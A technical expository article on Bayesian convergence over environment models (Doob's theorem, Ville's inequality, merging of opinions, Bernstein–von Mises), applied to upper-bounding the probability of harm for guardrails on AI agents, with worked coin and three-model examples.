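# Bayesian convergence over environment models and the bounds on risk it supports

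## A fixed but unknown environment, and what it means to bound its risk

Results on Bayesian convergence over environment models concern a learner that does not know which probabilistic law governs its environment. The learner assigns a probability to each law on a list of candidates and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule as it makes observations. Since Joseph Doob's theorem of 1949, statisticians have found conditions under which the law that generates the observations ends up with nearly all of the probability, or is at least unlikely to lose its share.

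These results matter for safety because a learner that cannot identify the true law may still be able to limit the danger under it. It can calculate the risk of a proposed action under each candidate that remains credible and treat the highest result as an upper bound on the real risk. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) defines an idealized agent that plans for the worst case among its most credible models. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) studies a guardrail, a check that runs before each action and blocks it if the estimated upper bound is too high.

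### Models, weights and harm

An environment model, also called a world-model, theory or hypothesis, assigns a probability to every possible next observation, given any possible history and the action the learner takes next. Multiplying the probabilities of successive observations gives the probability of a whole record of data. The model's likelihood is this product for the data that actually arrived.

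Before any data the learner gives each model i a prior weight P(i), and the weights sum to 1. Bayes' rule then sets the posterior, the weights after updating:

posterior weight of i = P(i) × likelihood of i ÷ (the sum of prior weight × likelihood over all models)

A model's weight rises relative to another's exactly when it assigned the observed data a higher probability than the other did. Cohen and Hutter's update multiplies only the probabilities of observations and rewards. It leaves out the probabilities of the agent's own actions, which cancel because the agent's policy is the same whichever model is true.

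Harm is treated as a yes-or-no event, with H = 1 if it happens, and each model assigns it a probability, called the model's harm probability, for a given action and history. In a simple case, Bengio and colleagues compute this by multiplying the model's probability of reaching each possible next state by the probability that the state counts as harmful, then adding up the results. Someone still has to define harm. The definition may be a recorded outcome in the data, or it may come from a fallible specification such as a language model's reading of human preferences. Bengio and colleagues propose representing any ambiguity in the specification in the posterior, so two models could match on every physical fact and still differ on whether an outcome is harmful.

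Two kinds of probability are easy to confuse here. A harm probability of 0.02 is a chance within a model, meaning that if the model is right, the action causes harm one time in fifty. A posterior weight of 0.02 describes the learner's ignorance about whether a model is right, because the environment is fixed and either always behaves according to that model or never does.

### A fixed law for a changing world

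The true model, written i*, generates the data. It is unknown to the learner and stays fixed throughout learning, but the environment it describes can change a great deal. For example, a pump might fail once in a thousand starts during its first five years and increasingly often after that. A single model describes the pump's whole life, including its ageing, so a learner whose class contains that model does not need to revise its framework when failures become more frequent.

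Cohen and Hutter rely on this generality. They note that in a small, stable environment with finitely many states, a cautious agent could watch a mentor and copy only the actions it has seen the mentor take in the current state. In a complex environment, hardly any state recurs exactly, and if the environment drifts, an action that was once safe in a given state may no longer be safe there. Their models may therefore depend on the entire history, and Cohen and Hutter assume neither the Markov property (that the current state contains all the relevant information) nor ergodicity (roughly, that the agent can always recover from a mistake). They require only that the true environment belong to a countable set of models. One such set, the semicomputable stochastic models, covers roughly every law that a computer program can approximate, and they consider it large enough to make the assumption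 harmless. However, nobody can expect to compute a posterior over that set.

Realizability is the assumption that the class contains i* and that P(i*) is above zero. Every guarantee discussed below requires it, and *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a forum critique of the harm bound, argues that without it the bound does not hold at all.

How the learner gets its data also matters. Data are independent when every observation comes from the same distribution and none influences another. An engineer could get close to this by running a machine many times under one fixed routine and sampling single steps at random from the logs. Data are history-dependent when the distribution of the next observation can depend on earlier ones. This describes a single run kept in its original order. It also describes nearly anything an agent gathers while it learns, because each observation changes the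 agent's beliefs, which change its next action, which affects what it observes next. An agent behind a guardrail gathers data this way, so Bengio and colleagues treat the independent case as unrealistic, though easier to analyse.

### Three models and one action

Suppose that after some data the learner is left with three models, A, B and C, and is considering one action.

| Model | Posterior weight | Harm probability | Weight × harm probability |
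|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.0009 |
| B | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.0018 |
| C | 0.01 | 0.4 | 0.0040 |

A learner that began with equal weights would reach these weights if A had assigned the data ten times the probability B did and ninety times the probability C did.

The posterior predictive, which is the average of the models' predictions weighted by the posterior, can understate the true risk. Here it is 0.0067, the sum of the table's last column. Let the rejection threshold, the highest harm probability at which the guardrail allows an action, be 1%. The average, 0.67%, is below the threshold, so the action goes ahead. If C is the true model, the risk is 40%, about sixty times the average. If B is true, the risk is 2%, which is also over the threshold. The average exceeds the true risk only if A is true.

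The average of 0.0067 is correct, but an average can be far below its largest input, here C's 0.4. A model with weight w can raise the average by at most w. If C's weight were 0.007 instead of 0.01, with the difference going to A, C could give the action a harm probability of 1 and the average would still be just under 1%.

Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a committee of wise humans. Each member has a theory of the world, all the theories fit the available data equally well, and one unknown member is right. Averaging their harm estimates gives each member an equal vote, which works well if the majority agrees with the member who is right, but can approve a harmful action if that member is in the minority. Taking the highest estimate avoids this, because the member who is right cannot have given a higher one. Bengio and colleagues add that real members are not equally wise, so the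 calculation should also account for how plausible each theory is. This matters for A, B and C, which differ greatly in plausibility.

### On average, or for the world at hand

Unlucky data can cause a method for bounding risk to produce an upper bound below the true probability of harm. A guarantee limits how often this happens, and "how often" can mean two things.

On one reading, imagine drawing a truth at random from the prior, letting it generate data, running the method, and repeating the whole procedure many times. The method has an averaged guarantee if it fails in at most a fraction δ of these repetitions. UBC's *Bayesian calibration*, a set of university notes, defines calibration through a thought experiment of this kind: simulate a true parameter and a dataset together, again and again, and a calibrated 90% interval should contain the parameter 90% of the time. On the other reading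 the truth stays put and only the data vary. The method then has a guarantee for the particular truth if, whichever model is i*, it succeeds with probability at least 1−δ over the data that i* generates. The number δ is the failure allowance. Written out:

averaged: the sum over all i of P(i) × (probability of failure if i is true) ≤ δ

particular: probability of failure if i* is true ≤ δ

A method's failure rate averaged over the prior can be low even if the method always fails in the true environment. Suppose the prior gives environments A, B and C weights of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, and a method never fails in A or B but always fails in C. Its average failure rate is 1%, so its designer could truthfully claim 99% reliability, but the method is useless if the true environment is C.

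Doob's theorem is itself an averaged result. *A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem* (Miller, 2018) explains that it guarantees the posterior will find the truth for a set of truths with prior probability 1. Critics have pointed out that this can guarantee very little. If the prior puts all its probability on a single point, the theorem still applies, but the learner will never discover any other truth. In *On the frequentist validity of Bayesian limits* (2016), Kleijn remarks that Doob's result may be all a Bayesian requires, whereas a frequentist, who judges a method by its behaviour under a fixed truth, requires strictly more and must restrict the prior to get it. The two requirements coincide when the class of models is countable and the averaged failure probability is exactly zero, because every model with positive prior weight must then have zero failure probability too. Bengio and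 colleagues use this step in their treatment of independent data, but it doesn't work when the allowed failure probability is above zero, whether 1% or any other value.

"This action has at most a 1% chance of causing harm here" is a statement about i*, so a safety claim of this kind needs the guarantee for the particular truth. There is a respectable case for using the weighted average, 0.0067, instead. If the weights express everything the learner knows, that is the right probability to bet with, and asking for more seems to count the same uncertainty twice. This seems correct for a manufacturer who ships ten thousand machines to sites that follow the A, B and C pattern in known proportions of 90, 9 and 1 percent, because its overall accident rate will be near 0.67%. The argument weakens when everybody shares one environment. If C is true, it is true for every copy of the agent and every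 repetition of the action, with no safer environments to lower the average, and ten independent repetitions bring the chance of at least one harm to 99.4%. The prior over environment models also rarely reflects known proportions, since designers choose it for breadth or convenience.

The literature on confidence sequences (sets of candidate values that contain the truth at all times, with a stated probability) addresses that last point. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, in *Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement* (2020), call the prior "working" to make clear that nobody has to believe it. Neiswanger and Ramdas, in *Uncertainty quantification using martingales for misspecified Gaussian processes* (2020), prove coverage for any fixed, unknown function in their setting and any nontrivial working prior. A bad prior widens the set, but the coverage guarantee still holds. *Confidence Estimation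 via Sequential Likelihood Mixing* (2025) generalizes the idea by showing that any realizable Bayesian model yields a set with the stronger guarantee, which holds for the particular truth. The set is built by comparing each candidate's posterior weight with its prior weight.

Some current safety work bounds risk averaged over possible environments rather than risk in the true one. A posterior probability is such an average, taken after observing the data. *Bayesian Safety Guarantees for Port-Hamiltonian Systems with Learned Energy Functions* (2025) studies controllers that must learn the energy function of a physical system. It calls a region safe when models with a total posterior probability of at least 1−η keep the system inside it forever. At η = 0.01, a region that is safe under A and B but unsafe under C would pass if C had a posterior probability of at most 0.01. In *Safety from Honesty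 in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) likewise measure the danger of deploying a trained predictor by the probability of harm under the posterior rather than under the true law. They acknowledge this, and they leave open whether the posterior reflects the relevant hazards.

The problem arises in practice in safe Bayesian optimization, where an algorithm tunes a system by trying new settings and must never try an unsafe one. SafeOpt algorithms try a setting only if the uncertainty band around the learned safety function stays within the safety limit there, and the safety proof requires that band to contain the one true function. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) reports that, to its authors' knowledge, all previous implementations had replaced the proven width of the band with a rule of thumb, usually two posterior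 standard deviations. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) shows that this substitution voids the guarantee and, in numerical experiments, can lead the algorithm to try unsafe settings.

### The worst case and its price

The simplest bound that holds whichever model is true is the highest harm probability that any model in the class assigns to the action. For A, B and C, that is 0.4. Because one of the three is true, the true risk is at most 0.4. The guardrail refuses the action when it uses this bound. The bound requires no assumption about the models' weights and no failure allowance.

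This is workable with three models but close to useless with a class broad enough to make realizability believable. Such a class also contains models that match A on every observation to date and then predict disaster at the next step, whatever the agent does. Past data cannot favor A over such a model, since both gave those data the same probabilities. The maximum over the class is therefore at or near 1 for every action, including waiting. Cohen and Hutter cite Gaskett's 2003 experimental finding that extreme pessimism does more harm than good, and Bengio lists overcautiousness first among the open problems in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*.

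The solution is to take the worst case over only some of the models, chosen by posterior weight. Cohen and Hutter's agent ranks its models by weight and adds them in order until they cover a chosen share of the total. With a share of 95%, it would include A, which has a weight of 0.90, and B, which brings the total to 0.99. The worst case among those two is 2%, so a guardrail with a 1% threshold would still refuse the action, but one with a 5% threshold would allow it. C, with its 40% risk, is excluded at this share but would be included at 99.5%. The worst case over a shortlist bounds the true risk only if i* is on the shortlist, and whether i* stays there depends on how its posterior weight changes as data come in.

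## How independent observations single out the true model

The posterior weight of the true model depends on its odds against each rival, and these odds are easiest to follow when the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution. By Bayes' rule, each observation multiplies the odds of the truth against a rival by the probability the truth gave that observation, divided by the probability the rival gave it. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

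log posterior odds = log prior odds + sum over observations of log(probability under the truth ÷ probability under the rival)

Bengio and colleagues point out that the terms of this sum are independent and identically distributed. The log-odds therefore follow a random walk whose average step is the relative entropy (Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence) of the true model with respect to the rival. After t observations the log-odds have risen by t times the relative entropy on average, so the data separate the two models faster when the relative entropy is larger.

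That speed is never negative. When the data come from the true model, the ratio of the rival's probability to the true model's has an expected value of at most 1. The average of a logarithm is at most the logarithm of the average, so the expected log of this ratio is at most 0, and it equals 0 only if the two models give the data the same distribution. Inverting the ratio flips the sign of its log, so the average step favors the true model whenever the two distributions differ.

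### A fair coin and a biased rival

Suppose the true model assigns probability 0.5 to a coin landing heads, and the only rival assigns 0.6. Each tails multiplies the odds in favor of the true model by 0.5/0.4, or 1.25, and each heads multiplies them by 0.5/0.6, or about 0.83. The natural logarithm of the odds therefore changes by +0.2231 after tails and −0.1823 after heads. Because the coin is fair, the two changes are equally likely, and the average change is about 0.0204 nats per toss (a nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms).

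If the prior odds are 99 to 1 against the true model, the log-odds start at −4.595. They rise by an average of 0.0204 per toss, so their mean reaches zero, which is even odds, after about 225 tosses.

Individual runs vary a lot around this average. The standard deviation of one step is about 0.203, ten times the mean step. After 225 tosses the standard deviation of the sum is about 3, so a run one standard deviation below average has odds of about 21 to 1 against the true model, and the rival is still more probable than the true model in roughly half of all runs. The true model eventually becomes more probable because the average rise is proportional to t and the standard deviation only to the square root of t. At 10,000 tosses the average rise is 204 and the standard deviation is 20.

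Rivals closer to the truth take much longer to rule out. Against a rival that puts heads at 0.51, the relative entropy is 0.0002 nats, and the average path from the same prior odds takes about 23,000 tosses. When the gap in probability is small, halving it quadruples the number of tosses.

Relative entropy also depends on which of the two models is true. If the coin is fair and the rival model is that it always lands heads, the first tails eliminates the rival, and the relative entropy is infinite. If the coin always lands heads and the rival model is that it is fair, each toss only doubles the odds in favor of the true model, and the rival's probability never reaches zero.

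When the class is finite, the result follows from the law of large numbers. The average step in the log-odds against each rival converges to the relative entropy with probability 1, so the log-odds eventually pass any chosen level and stay above it. Because there are finitely many rivals, there is a time after which the log-odds against all of them are above that level, and from then on the true model has nearly all the posterior weight. That time depends on which observations happen to occur, so this argument does not determine it.

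### From an average to a guarantee

Quantifying this requires a bound on how often the data mislead. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity exceeds a given level with probability at most its expected value divided by that level. Applying this directly to the likelihood ratio of rival to truth gives a bound that does not improve with more tosses. Each toss of the fair coin multiplies the ratio by 1.2 or 0.8, which average 1, so the expected ratio is still 1 after a million tosses. By then the ratio is close to zero in nearly every run, but a tiny fraction of runs with far too many heads have ratios large enough to keep the average at 1.

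Taking the square root first reduces the influence of those runs. The square roots of 1.2 and 0.8 average about 0.9949. Choi and Ramamoorthi (2008), in *Remarks on consistency of posterior distributions*, call this average the affinity of the two distributions, written ρ here. ρ is below 1 whenever the models differ. Because the tosses are independent, the expected square root of the likelihood ratio after t tosses is ρ^t. Walker (2004), in *New approaches to Bayesian consistency*, uses the same shrinkage by a fixed factor per observation to prove convergence in much larger classes of models.

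In the coin example, the rival's posterior odds are 99 times the likelihood ratio. They exceed 1 to 100 only if the ratio exceeds 1/9,900, which means that its square root exceeds about 1/99.5. By Markov's inequality,

probability that the rival keeps odds above 1 to 100 ≤ 99.5 × ρ^t

The right-hand side falls to 5% at about 1,500 tosses, more than six times the 225 tosses at which the average path reaches even odds. The difference has several causes.

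| Requirement | Tosses |
|---|---|
| Average log-odds reach even | 225 |
| Average log-odds reach 100 to 1 for the truth | 451 |
| Odds reach 100 to 1 in 95% of runs (normal approximation) | about 960 |
| The same, by the square-root bound | about 1,500 |
| Odds reach 100 to 1 and stay there in 95% of runs, by the same bound | about 2,540 |

The first doubling comes from a more demanding target, since the log-odds have to rise by 9.2 nats instead of 4.6. The second comes from requiring 95% of runs to reach the target. About half of all runs lie below the average path, so the average has to be 1.645 standard deviations above the target. Only the step from 960 to 1,500 comes from slack in the method. The square-root bound in effect uses a gain of 0.0102 nats per toss, half the relative entropy, and adds 6 nats to the target to cover the 5% allowance. Some of this slack comes from using a square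 root, which is convenient but not optimal. A cube root would lower the figure to about 1,340.

The last row matters to a learner that acts repeatedly, because the figure of 1,500 covers the odds only at that toss, and the rival could recover later. The bounds for all later tosses form a geometric series, whose sum falls to 5% at about 2,540 tosses.

The same calculation works for many rivals at once, because the square root of a sum is never more than the sum of the square roots. If every rival has an affinity of at most ρ with the truth, then for any level ε

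probability that the rivals' combined odds exceed ε ≤ ρ^t × (sum of the square roots of the rivals' prior weights) ÷ √(ε × P(i*))

With equal prior weights and ρ = 0.995, multiplying the number of rivals by ten adds only about 459 observations. A learner cannot calculate ρ directly because it does not know which model is true. If the class is finite, it can instead calculate the affinity of every pair of models in advance. It can then use the largest affinity and the smallest prior weight to find a number of observations that is sufficient whichever model is true.

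### Doob's theorem for infinitely many rivals

The law-of-large-numbers argument does not work when the class is infinite. Each rival still eventually falls behind the true model, but there may be no single time after which all of them have, and the combined weight of those that remain could in principle stay large. The square-root bound does not always help either, since an infinite class can contain rivals arbitrarily close to the truth, with affinities arbitrarily close to 1.

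Doob's theorem covers this case if the class is countable (its members can be put in a list). Locker (2009), in *Doob at Lyon*, traces the theorem to a lecture at a probability colloquium in the summer of 1948. Doob's paper only outlined a proof, and *A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem* supplies the details.

The proof begins with a hypothetical draw of the true model from the prior, followed by independent data from that model. The posterior weight of model i is then the probability, given the data so far, that i was the model drawn. The learner cannot expect this probability to rise or fall, because if it expected a higher value after the next observation, it should already assign a higher value now. This property makes the sequence of posterior weights a martingale, and a martingale that stays between 0 and 1 converges with probability 1. Here the limit is the probability that i is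 the true model given the infinite sequence of data.

In an infinite sequence of independent draws, the observed frequency of each event converges to its true probability, by the law of large numbers. The data therefore determine the distribution that generated them. If no two models share a distribution, this identifies the true model, so its limiting weight is 1 and that of every other model is 0. For continuous classes, most of the detailed proof goes into showing that the function from data to model is measurable, which is surprisingly hard. A countable class largely avoids this difficulty.

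So far the result holds only on average over the prior. In a countable class that is enough for every truth with positive prior weight, because the overall probability of convergence is a weighted sum:

1 = sum over all i of P(i) × (probability of convergence if i is true)

If a model with prior weight 0.01 had even a 5% chance of failure, the sum would be at most 0.9995.

By the same theorem, the posterior mean of any quantity with a finite prior mean converges to the quantity's true value. *Robust Control under Stationary Ambiguity* (2026) applies this to a quantity and its square to show that the posterior variance goes to zero. If the probability that a fixed action causes harm depends only on the model, the posterior predictive probability of harm therefore converges to the true risk. In the earlier example with models A, B and C, the average of 0.0067 was far too low if C was true.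 With enough independent data of a kind that distinguishes the three models, the average would approach C's 0.4, so relying on it is most dangerous before then.

Bengio and colleagues conclude from Doob's theorem that the true model has the largest posterior weight from some time N onward. Their harm bound for independent data applies only from then on. The theorem does not give a value for N, which depends on the unknown true model and on the data, so a learner cannot check whether N has passed.

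Convergence can also be slower than exponential, even when the true model starts with half the prior weight. Choi and Ramamoorthi take a prior whose posterior fails to converge on a certain true model and mix it in equal parts with a point mass on that model. Doob's theorem then guarantees convergence, but they show that the weight on the other models cannot fall exponentially, because if it did, the original prior's posterior would have converged too. They write that they had believed convergence with independent, identically distributed data was always exponential.

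Walker shows that this kind of slowness cannot occur for rivals at a fixed distance from the truth if the square roots of the prior weights have a finite sum. Weights that halve from one model to the next satisfy this condition, but weights proportional to 1/k² do not, because their square roots are proportional to 1/k and the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... grows without limit. The condition does not help with rivals that get arbitrarily close to the truth, and no single rate can cover all of those.

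### Smooth families and the Bernstein–von Mises theorem

A learner might instead consider every bias of the coin between 0 and 1, with a smooth prior density over them. No single bias then has positive prior weight, so the last step of Doob's argument doesn't apply. The posterior still concentrates around the true bias for every value outside a set of prior probability zero, but Doob's theorem doesn't show whether a given value, such as 0.5, belongs to that set. A theorem Lorraine Schwartz proved in the 1960s can be used to check a particular value, because it guarantees convergence at every truth that meets two conditions. As *Asymptotic normality, concentration, and coverage of generalized posteriors* (2019) explains, the prior must put positive weight on models close to the truth in relative entropy, and it must be possible to test the truth against models farther away using the data.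 Without such conditions, the posterior can fail to converge on the truth in some infinite-dimensional classes.

For smooth families with finitely many parameters, the Bernstein–von Mises theorem describes the shape of the posterior as well as its destination. Close to the true parameter, relative entropy grows with the square of the distance:

relative entropy ≈ ½ × Fisher information × (distance from the true parameter)²

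Fisher information measures how sharply the likelihood responds to the parameter. For a fair coin it is 4, so the formula gives 0.02 nats for a rival model with bias 0.6, close to the exact 0.0204. After t observations the log posterior is therefore roughly a downward parabola, and exponentiating such a parabola gives a normal curve. By the theorem, the posterior becomes indistinguishable from a normal distribution centered on the maximum likelihood estimate (the parameter value that makes the data most probable), with variance 1 ÷ (t × Fisher information). The posterior standard deviation for the coin's bias is about 0.033 after 225 tosses and 0.013 after 1,500.

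By the Bernstein-von Mises theorem, in the limit of many observations, a 95% posterior interval contains the true parameter in 95% of datasets, whichever value is true. The choice of prior stops mattering as long as its density is continuous and positive at that value. Brunel (2026), in *Bernstein-von Mises theorem for log-concave posteriors*, replaces the usual smoothness conditions with the requirement that the log-likelihood and the log of the prior density be concave in the parameter. *Semiparametric Bernstein-von Mises theorems from Stein's method* (2026) gives explicit bounds on the error of the normal approximation at a finite sample size, which the classical theorem lacks.

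The approximation is less useful in the tails, where a cautious learner most needs it. If the normal curve's probability for a set of parameters can be off by up to 0.01, the learner cannot use it to establish that a dangerous set has a posterior probability of 0.001.

### Models the data cannot separate

The results above require the models to be distinct, meaning they assign different distributions to the data. If two models assign the same distribution, every likelihood ratio between them is 1, their relative entropy is 0, and their posterior odds always equal their prior odds. If one of them is true, the posterior converges on the pair and divides its weight between them in proportion to their priors.

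Duplicates of this kind are harmless if they also assign the same probabilities of harm, because the learner can merge them and add their weights. They are a serious problem if those probabilities differ and the data don't record harm. Suppose the true model gives an action a harm probability of 0.2, and a duplicate that matches it on all observable data gives 0.001. With equal prior weights, the posterior predictive settles at about 0.1, half the true risk, and more data of the same kind will not correct it.

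In a continuous class, the posterior may fail to single out the true model even if every pair of models differs. Bariletto, Flores and Walker (2025) study sequences of models whose densities oscillate faster and faster around the true density in *Posterior Consistency in Parametric Models via a Tighter Notion of Identifiability*. The models' cumulative distributions approach the true one, but their densities stay far from the true density, and the posterior may concentrate on these models instead of on the truth. Bariletto and colleagues argue that this can easily happen in infinite-dimensional classes but is implausible with finitely many parameters, because the modeler would have to know the true density exactly to make the models oscillate around it.

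Observations can also fail to distinguish between different models if they become less informative over time. Choi and Ramamoorthi consider independent measurements that equal an unknown slope times a setting chosen in advance, plus normal noise with variance 1. If the squares of the settings have a finite sum, Doob's conclusion fails. For example, take settings of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and compare slopes of 0 and 1. Every measurement has a different distribution under the two slopes, but the relative entropy between the two distributions of the i-th measurement is only 1/(2i²) nats. Over infinitely many measurements this adds up to about 0.82 nats, so the log-odds of the true slope rise on average by only about 0.82, the same increase as multiplying its odds by 2.3 once.

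## What survives when observations depend on the past

When observations depend on the past, the proof of Doob's theorem fails at the step where the infinite record of data identifies the true model. Each posterior weight still converges, but even an infinite record may fit several models equally well, and the weight of the true model may converge to a value far below 1.

The simplest obstacle to convergence is a false model that differs from the true one in a single prediction. Suppose the two disagree about whether a newly installed pump will pass its first start-up test, but give the same probabilities to everything that happens afterwards. The test result changes the odds between them, but no later observation does, so the learner cannot recover if the result favors the false model.

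### Why the truth rarely loses much weight

There is still a limit on how far the true model can fall. It is easiest to find by following the inverse of the true model's weight:

W = 1 ÷ (posterior weight of i*)

With a prior weight of 0.1, W starts at 10, and it rises whenever the truth loses weight. When an observation z arrives, Bayes' rule multiplies the weight of the truth by the probability the truth gave z, divided by the posterior predictive probability of z. W therefore changes by the inverse factor:

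W after z = W before z × (posterior predictive probability of z ÷ true probability of z)

To find the average of W after the next observation, multiply each possible result by its true probability and add up. The true probabilities cancel:

average W after = W before × (sum of the posterior predictive probabilities of all z that the truth considers possible)

The posterior predictive probabilities of all observations sum to 1, so the sum over observations the truth allows is at most 1. W therefore does not rise on average, which makes it a supermartingale. That restricted sum is below 1 only if some rival gives positive probability to an observation that the truth rules out.

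This proof, which Bengio and colleagues give in full, does not assume that observations are independent. Every probability in it is conditional on the history so far, and the argument holds for any history. The agent's behavior doesn't matter because the probabilities of its actions cancel. Cohen and Hutter state their version for every possible policy.

The weight of the truth rises or stays level on average, because the average of a reciprocal is at least the reciprocal of the average. Its inverse, W, is more useful here because W is large exactly when the weight is small, and the standard inequalities limit how often a non-negative quantity becomes large.

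### Ville's inequality and the floor

Jean Ville showed in 1939 that a non-negative supermartingale W ever reaches a level λ with probability at most its starting value divided by λ. A version of W that stops changing once it reaches λ still doesn't rise on average, so its average never exceeds the starting value. If W reaches λ in a fraction p of runs, those runs alone contribute at least p × λ to that average, so p × λ is at most the starting value.

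Bengio and colleagues compare W to the price of a stock. Suppose an investor buys at the starting price and sells once the price reaches 1/δ times that amount. If that happened with probability above δ, the investor would profit on average, which is impossible because the price does not rise on average.

W starts at 1/P(i*). Setting λ to 1/(δP(i*)) gives the floor:

with probability at least 1−δ, posterior weight of i* ≥ δ × P(i*) at every time

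For a prior weight of 0.1 and a failure allowance of 5%, the floor is 0.005. This floor is useful to an agent that acts repeatedly because it applies at every time. Markov's inequality would give the same floor for any single time chosen in advance, but adding up a 5% failure probability over twenty steps gives 100%. Ville's inequality covers all future times with a single 5% allowance.

The square-root bound for independent data also covers all later times, but in the coin example it applies only after about 2,540 tosses. The floor applies from the start, even if some rival models stop differing from the true one, but it is a much weaker guarantee because a weight of 0.005 is far from convergence.

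Because δ can be arbitrarily small, the weight of the truth stays above some positive level forever with probability 1, which is the form of the result that Cohen and Hutter prove. The level depends on which data arrive, so a learner that needs a specific lower bound has to choose a δ and accept the corresponding risk.

### One unlucky observation

Bengio and colleagues use a small example to show that the floor can hardly be improved. There are two models, and each observation is 0 or 1. The first observation is 1 with probability δ under the true model and with certainty under the rival. Every later observation is a fair coin flip under both models.

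Let δ be 0.05 and the prior weight of the truth 0.1. In 95% of runs the first observation is 0, which eliminates the rival and takes the weight of the truth to 1. In the other 5% the first observation is 1, and the weight becomes

0.1 × 0.05 ÷ (0.1 × 0.05 + 0.9 × 1) = 0.005 ÷ 0.905 ≈ 0.0055

The true model's weight stays there forever, because the two models agree about everything that follows. The floor is 0.005, so in this example the weight falls almost to the floor, and does so with the full 5% probability. W rises from 10 to 181 in the unlucky runs and falls to 1 in the others, so its average is 0.05 × 181 + 0.95 × 1 = 10, the same as its starting value.

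The small remaining gap arises because the proof of the floor doesn't use the fact that W is never less than 1. Applying Ville's inequality to W − 1, the odds against the truth, shows that with probability at least 1−δ the odds on the truth never fall below δ times their prior value. Here the prior odds are 1 to 9, so the lower limit is 1 to 180, or a weight of 1/181, which is exactly the weight in the example. The refinement makes little difference when the prior weight is small. At a prior weight of 0.01, it raises the floor only from 0.0005 to about 0.000505.

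In an unlucky run, the learner becomes and remains more than 99% confident in a false model. Its forecasts are still correct from the second observation onward, because the coin is fair under both models.

### Forecasts of the future merge

The floor leads to accurate forecasts in general. The weight of the truth converges to a limit above zero. Each observation multiplies that weight by the ratio of the observation's true probability to its posterior predictive probability. The weight can converge to a positive value only if this ratio approaches 1, so the learner's probabilities for what it observes approach the true ones.

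David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a stronger result in 1962. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, a lecture on their theorem, describes two people who hold different beliefs about a process and watch the same data indefinitely. If one person's beliefs are the true probabilities, and the other gives positive probability to every event that has positive true probability, a condition called absolute continuity, then their forecasts merge with probability 1. They merge in total variation, which means that the largest gap between the probabilities they give to any one event goes to zero. This includes events that concern the entire future, such as the pump failing at some point.

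A Bayesian learner with a countable class of models meets the condition whenever the true model has positive prior weight P(i*). Its forecast is a weighted average that includes the true model, so it gives every event at least P(i*) times the event's true probability. If two learners with different priors each give the true model positive weight, both merge with the truth and therefore with each other. This is why people cite the theorem when critics object that Bayesian conclusions depend on an arbitrary choice of prior.

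A smooth prior over a coin's bias does not meet the condition. If the coin is fair, the long-run frequency of heads is exactly one half with probability 1, but the learner gives this event probability 0 because no single bias has positive weight. That probability stays at 0 after any number of tosses, although the learner's forecasts for the next toss, or the next hundred, still approach the true ones. The guarantee about the infinite future therefore depends on a countable class or some other way of giving the truth positive weight.

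### A budget for prediction errors

Results on merging of opinions give no rate of convergence, but a bound that goes back to Ray Solomonoff and Marcus Hutter limits the total error. The bound follows from the logarithm of the true model's posterior weight, which starts at ln P(i*) and can never exceed 0. Each observation adds the logarithm of the ratio of its true probability to its posterior predictive probability. Under the true model, the expected change is the relative entropy of the true forecast with respect to the learner's forecast.

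So whenever the learner's forecast is wrong, the truth gains weight on average, and by an amount that measures the error. The total gain cannot exceed ln(1/P(i*)), and neither can the expected total of the errors. Relative entropy in nats is never less than the squared difference between the two forecasts, added up over all possible observations. Therefore

expected total squared prediction error, over all time ≤ ln(1/P(i*))

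The logarithm makes this limit small even for tiny prior weights. The limit is 2.3 for a prior weight of 0.1 and 13.8 for a prior weight of one in a million. Like the floor, it doesn't require the observations to be independent.

A coin forecast that is off by 0.1 has a squared error of 0.02, 0.01 each for heads and tails. With a prior weight of 0.01 the limit is 4.6, so on average the learner can make at most 230 forecasts that are off by 0.1 or more. The example of the fair coin and its biased rival comes close to this, because the learner's first forecast is off by almost 0.1 and the average path reaches even odds after about 225 tosses.

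The bound does not restrict when the errors occur. A rival might match the truth for a million steps and then differ, so that the errors begin only then. The learner therefore cannot infer from a long accurate record that it has few errors left to make. A small total can also include one very bad forecast, because the squared error of a single forecast is at most 2. In the example with the unlucky first observation, the limit is 2.3. The first forecast has a squared error of 1.46, and the later forecasts have no error.

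### From the average to each leading model

A cautious learner takes the worst case over individual models, and those models can be wrong even when their average is accurate. For example, if a coin is fair, two equally weighted models that give heads probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6 are both wrong, but their average of 0.5 is correct.

Cohen and Hutter's Merging of Top Opinions lemma addresses this for their agent's shortlist, the top-ranked models that together cover a chosen share of the posterior. For any share below 100%, the largest total variation distance between the truth and any model on the shortlist goes to zero with probability 1.

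The proof starts from Hutter's earlier result that every model either merges with the truth or loses all its weight in the limit. This would be enough for a finite class. In an infinite class, each false model might lose its weight only for another to take its place, so that the shortlist always contained some model about to predict wrongly. Cohen and Hutter rule this out by proving that the limits of the posterior weights add up to 1, a fact they could not find in the literature.

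The proof separates out a finite group of models with nearly all of the prior weight and treats the rest as a single combined model. For the combined model to keep regaining a fixed share of the posterior, its likelihood would have to exceed the truth's by some large factor c infinitely often. The probability of that is at most 1/c. The combined model's prior weight can be made arbitrarily small, so c can be made arbitrarily large, and the probability goes to zero. The shortlist therefore eventually contains only models from a finite group, all of which merge with the truth.

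The lemma does not establish how fast this happens. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) proves a bound on the total error, the Top Model Convergence theorem, for a different shortlist. Its plausible set contains every model whose posterior weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that model and all models ranked above it. With the earlier weights of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 for models A, B and C, and α set to 0.05, the plausible set contains A and B. A always qualifies because it ranks first. B qualifies because 0.09 is about 9% of 0.99, and C fails because 0.01 is 1% of the total.

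For each possible next observation, take the lowest probability that any plausible model gives it. The theorem bounds the squared gaps between these lowest probabilities and the true ones, added up over observations and over all time:

expected total squared gap ≤ (24 ÷ P(i*) + 12) ÷ α³

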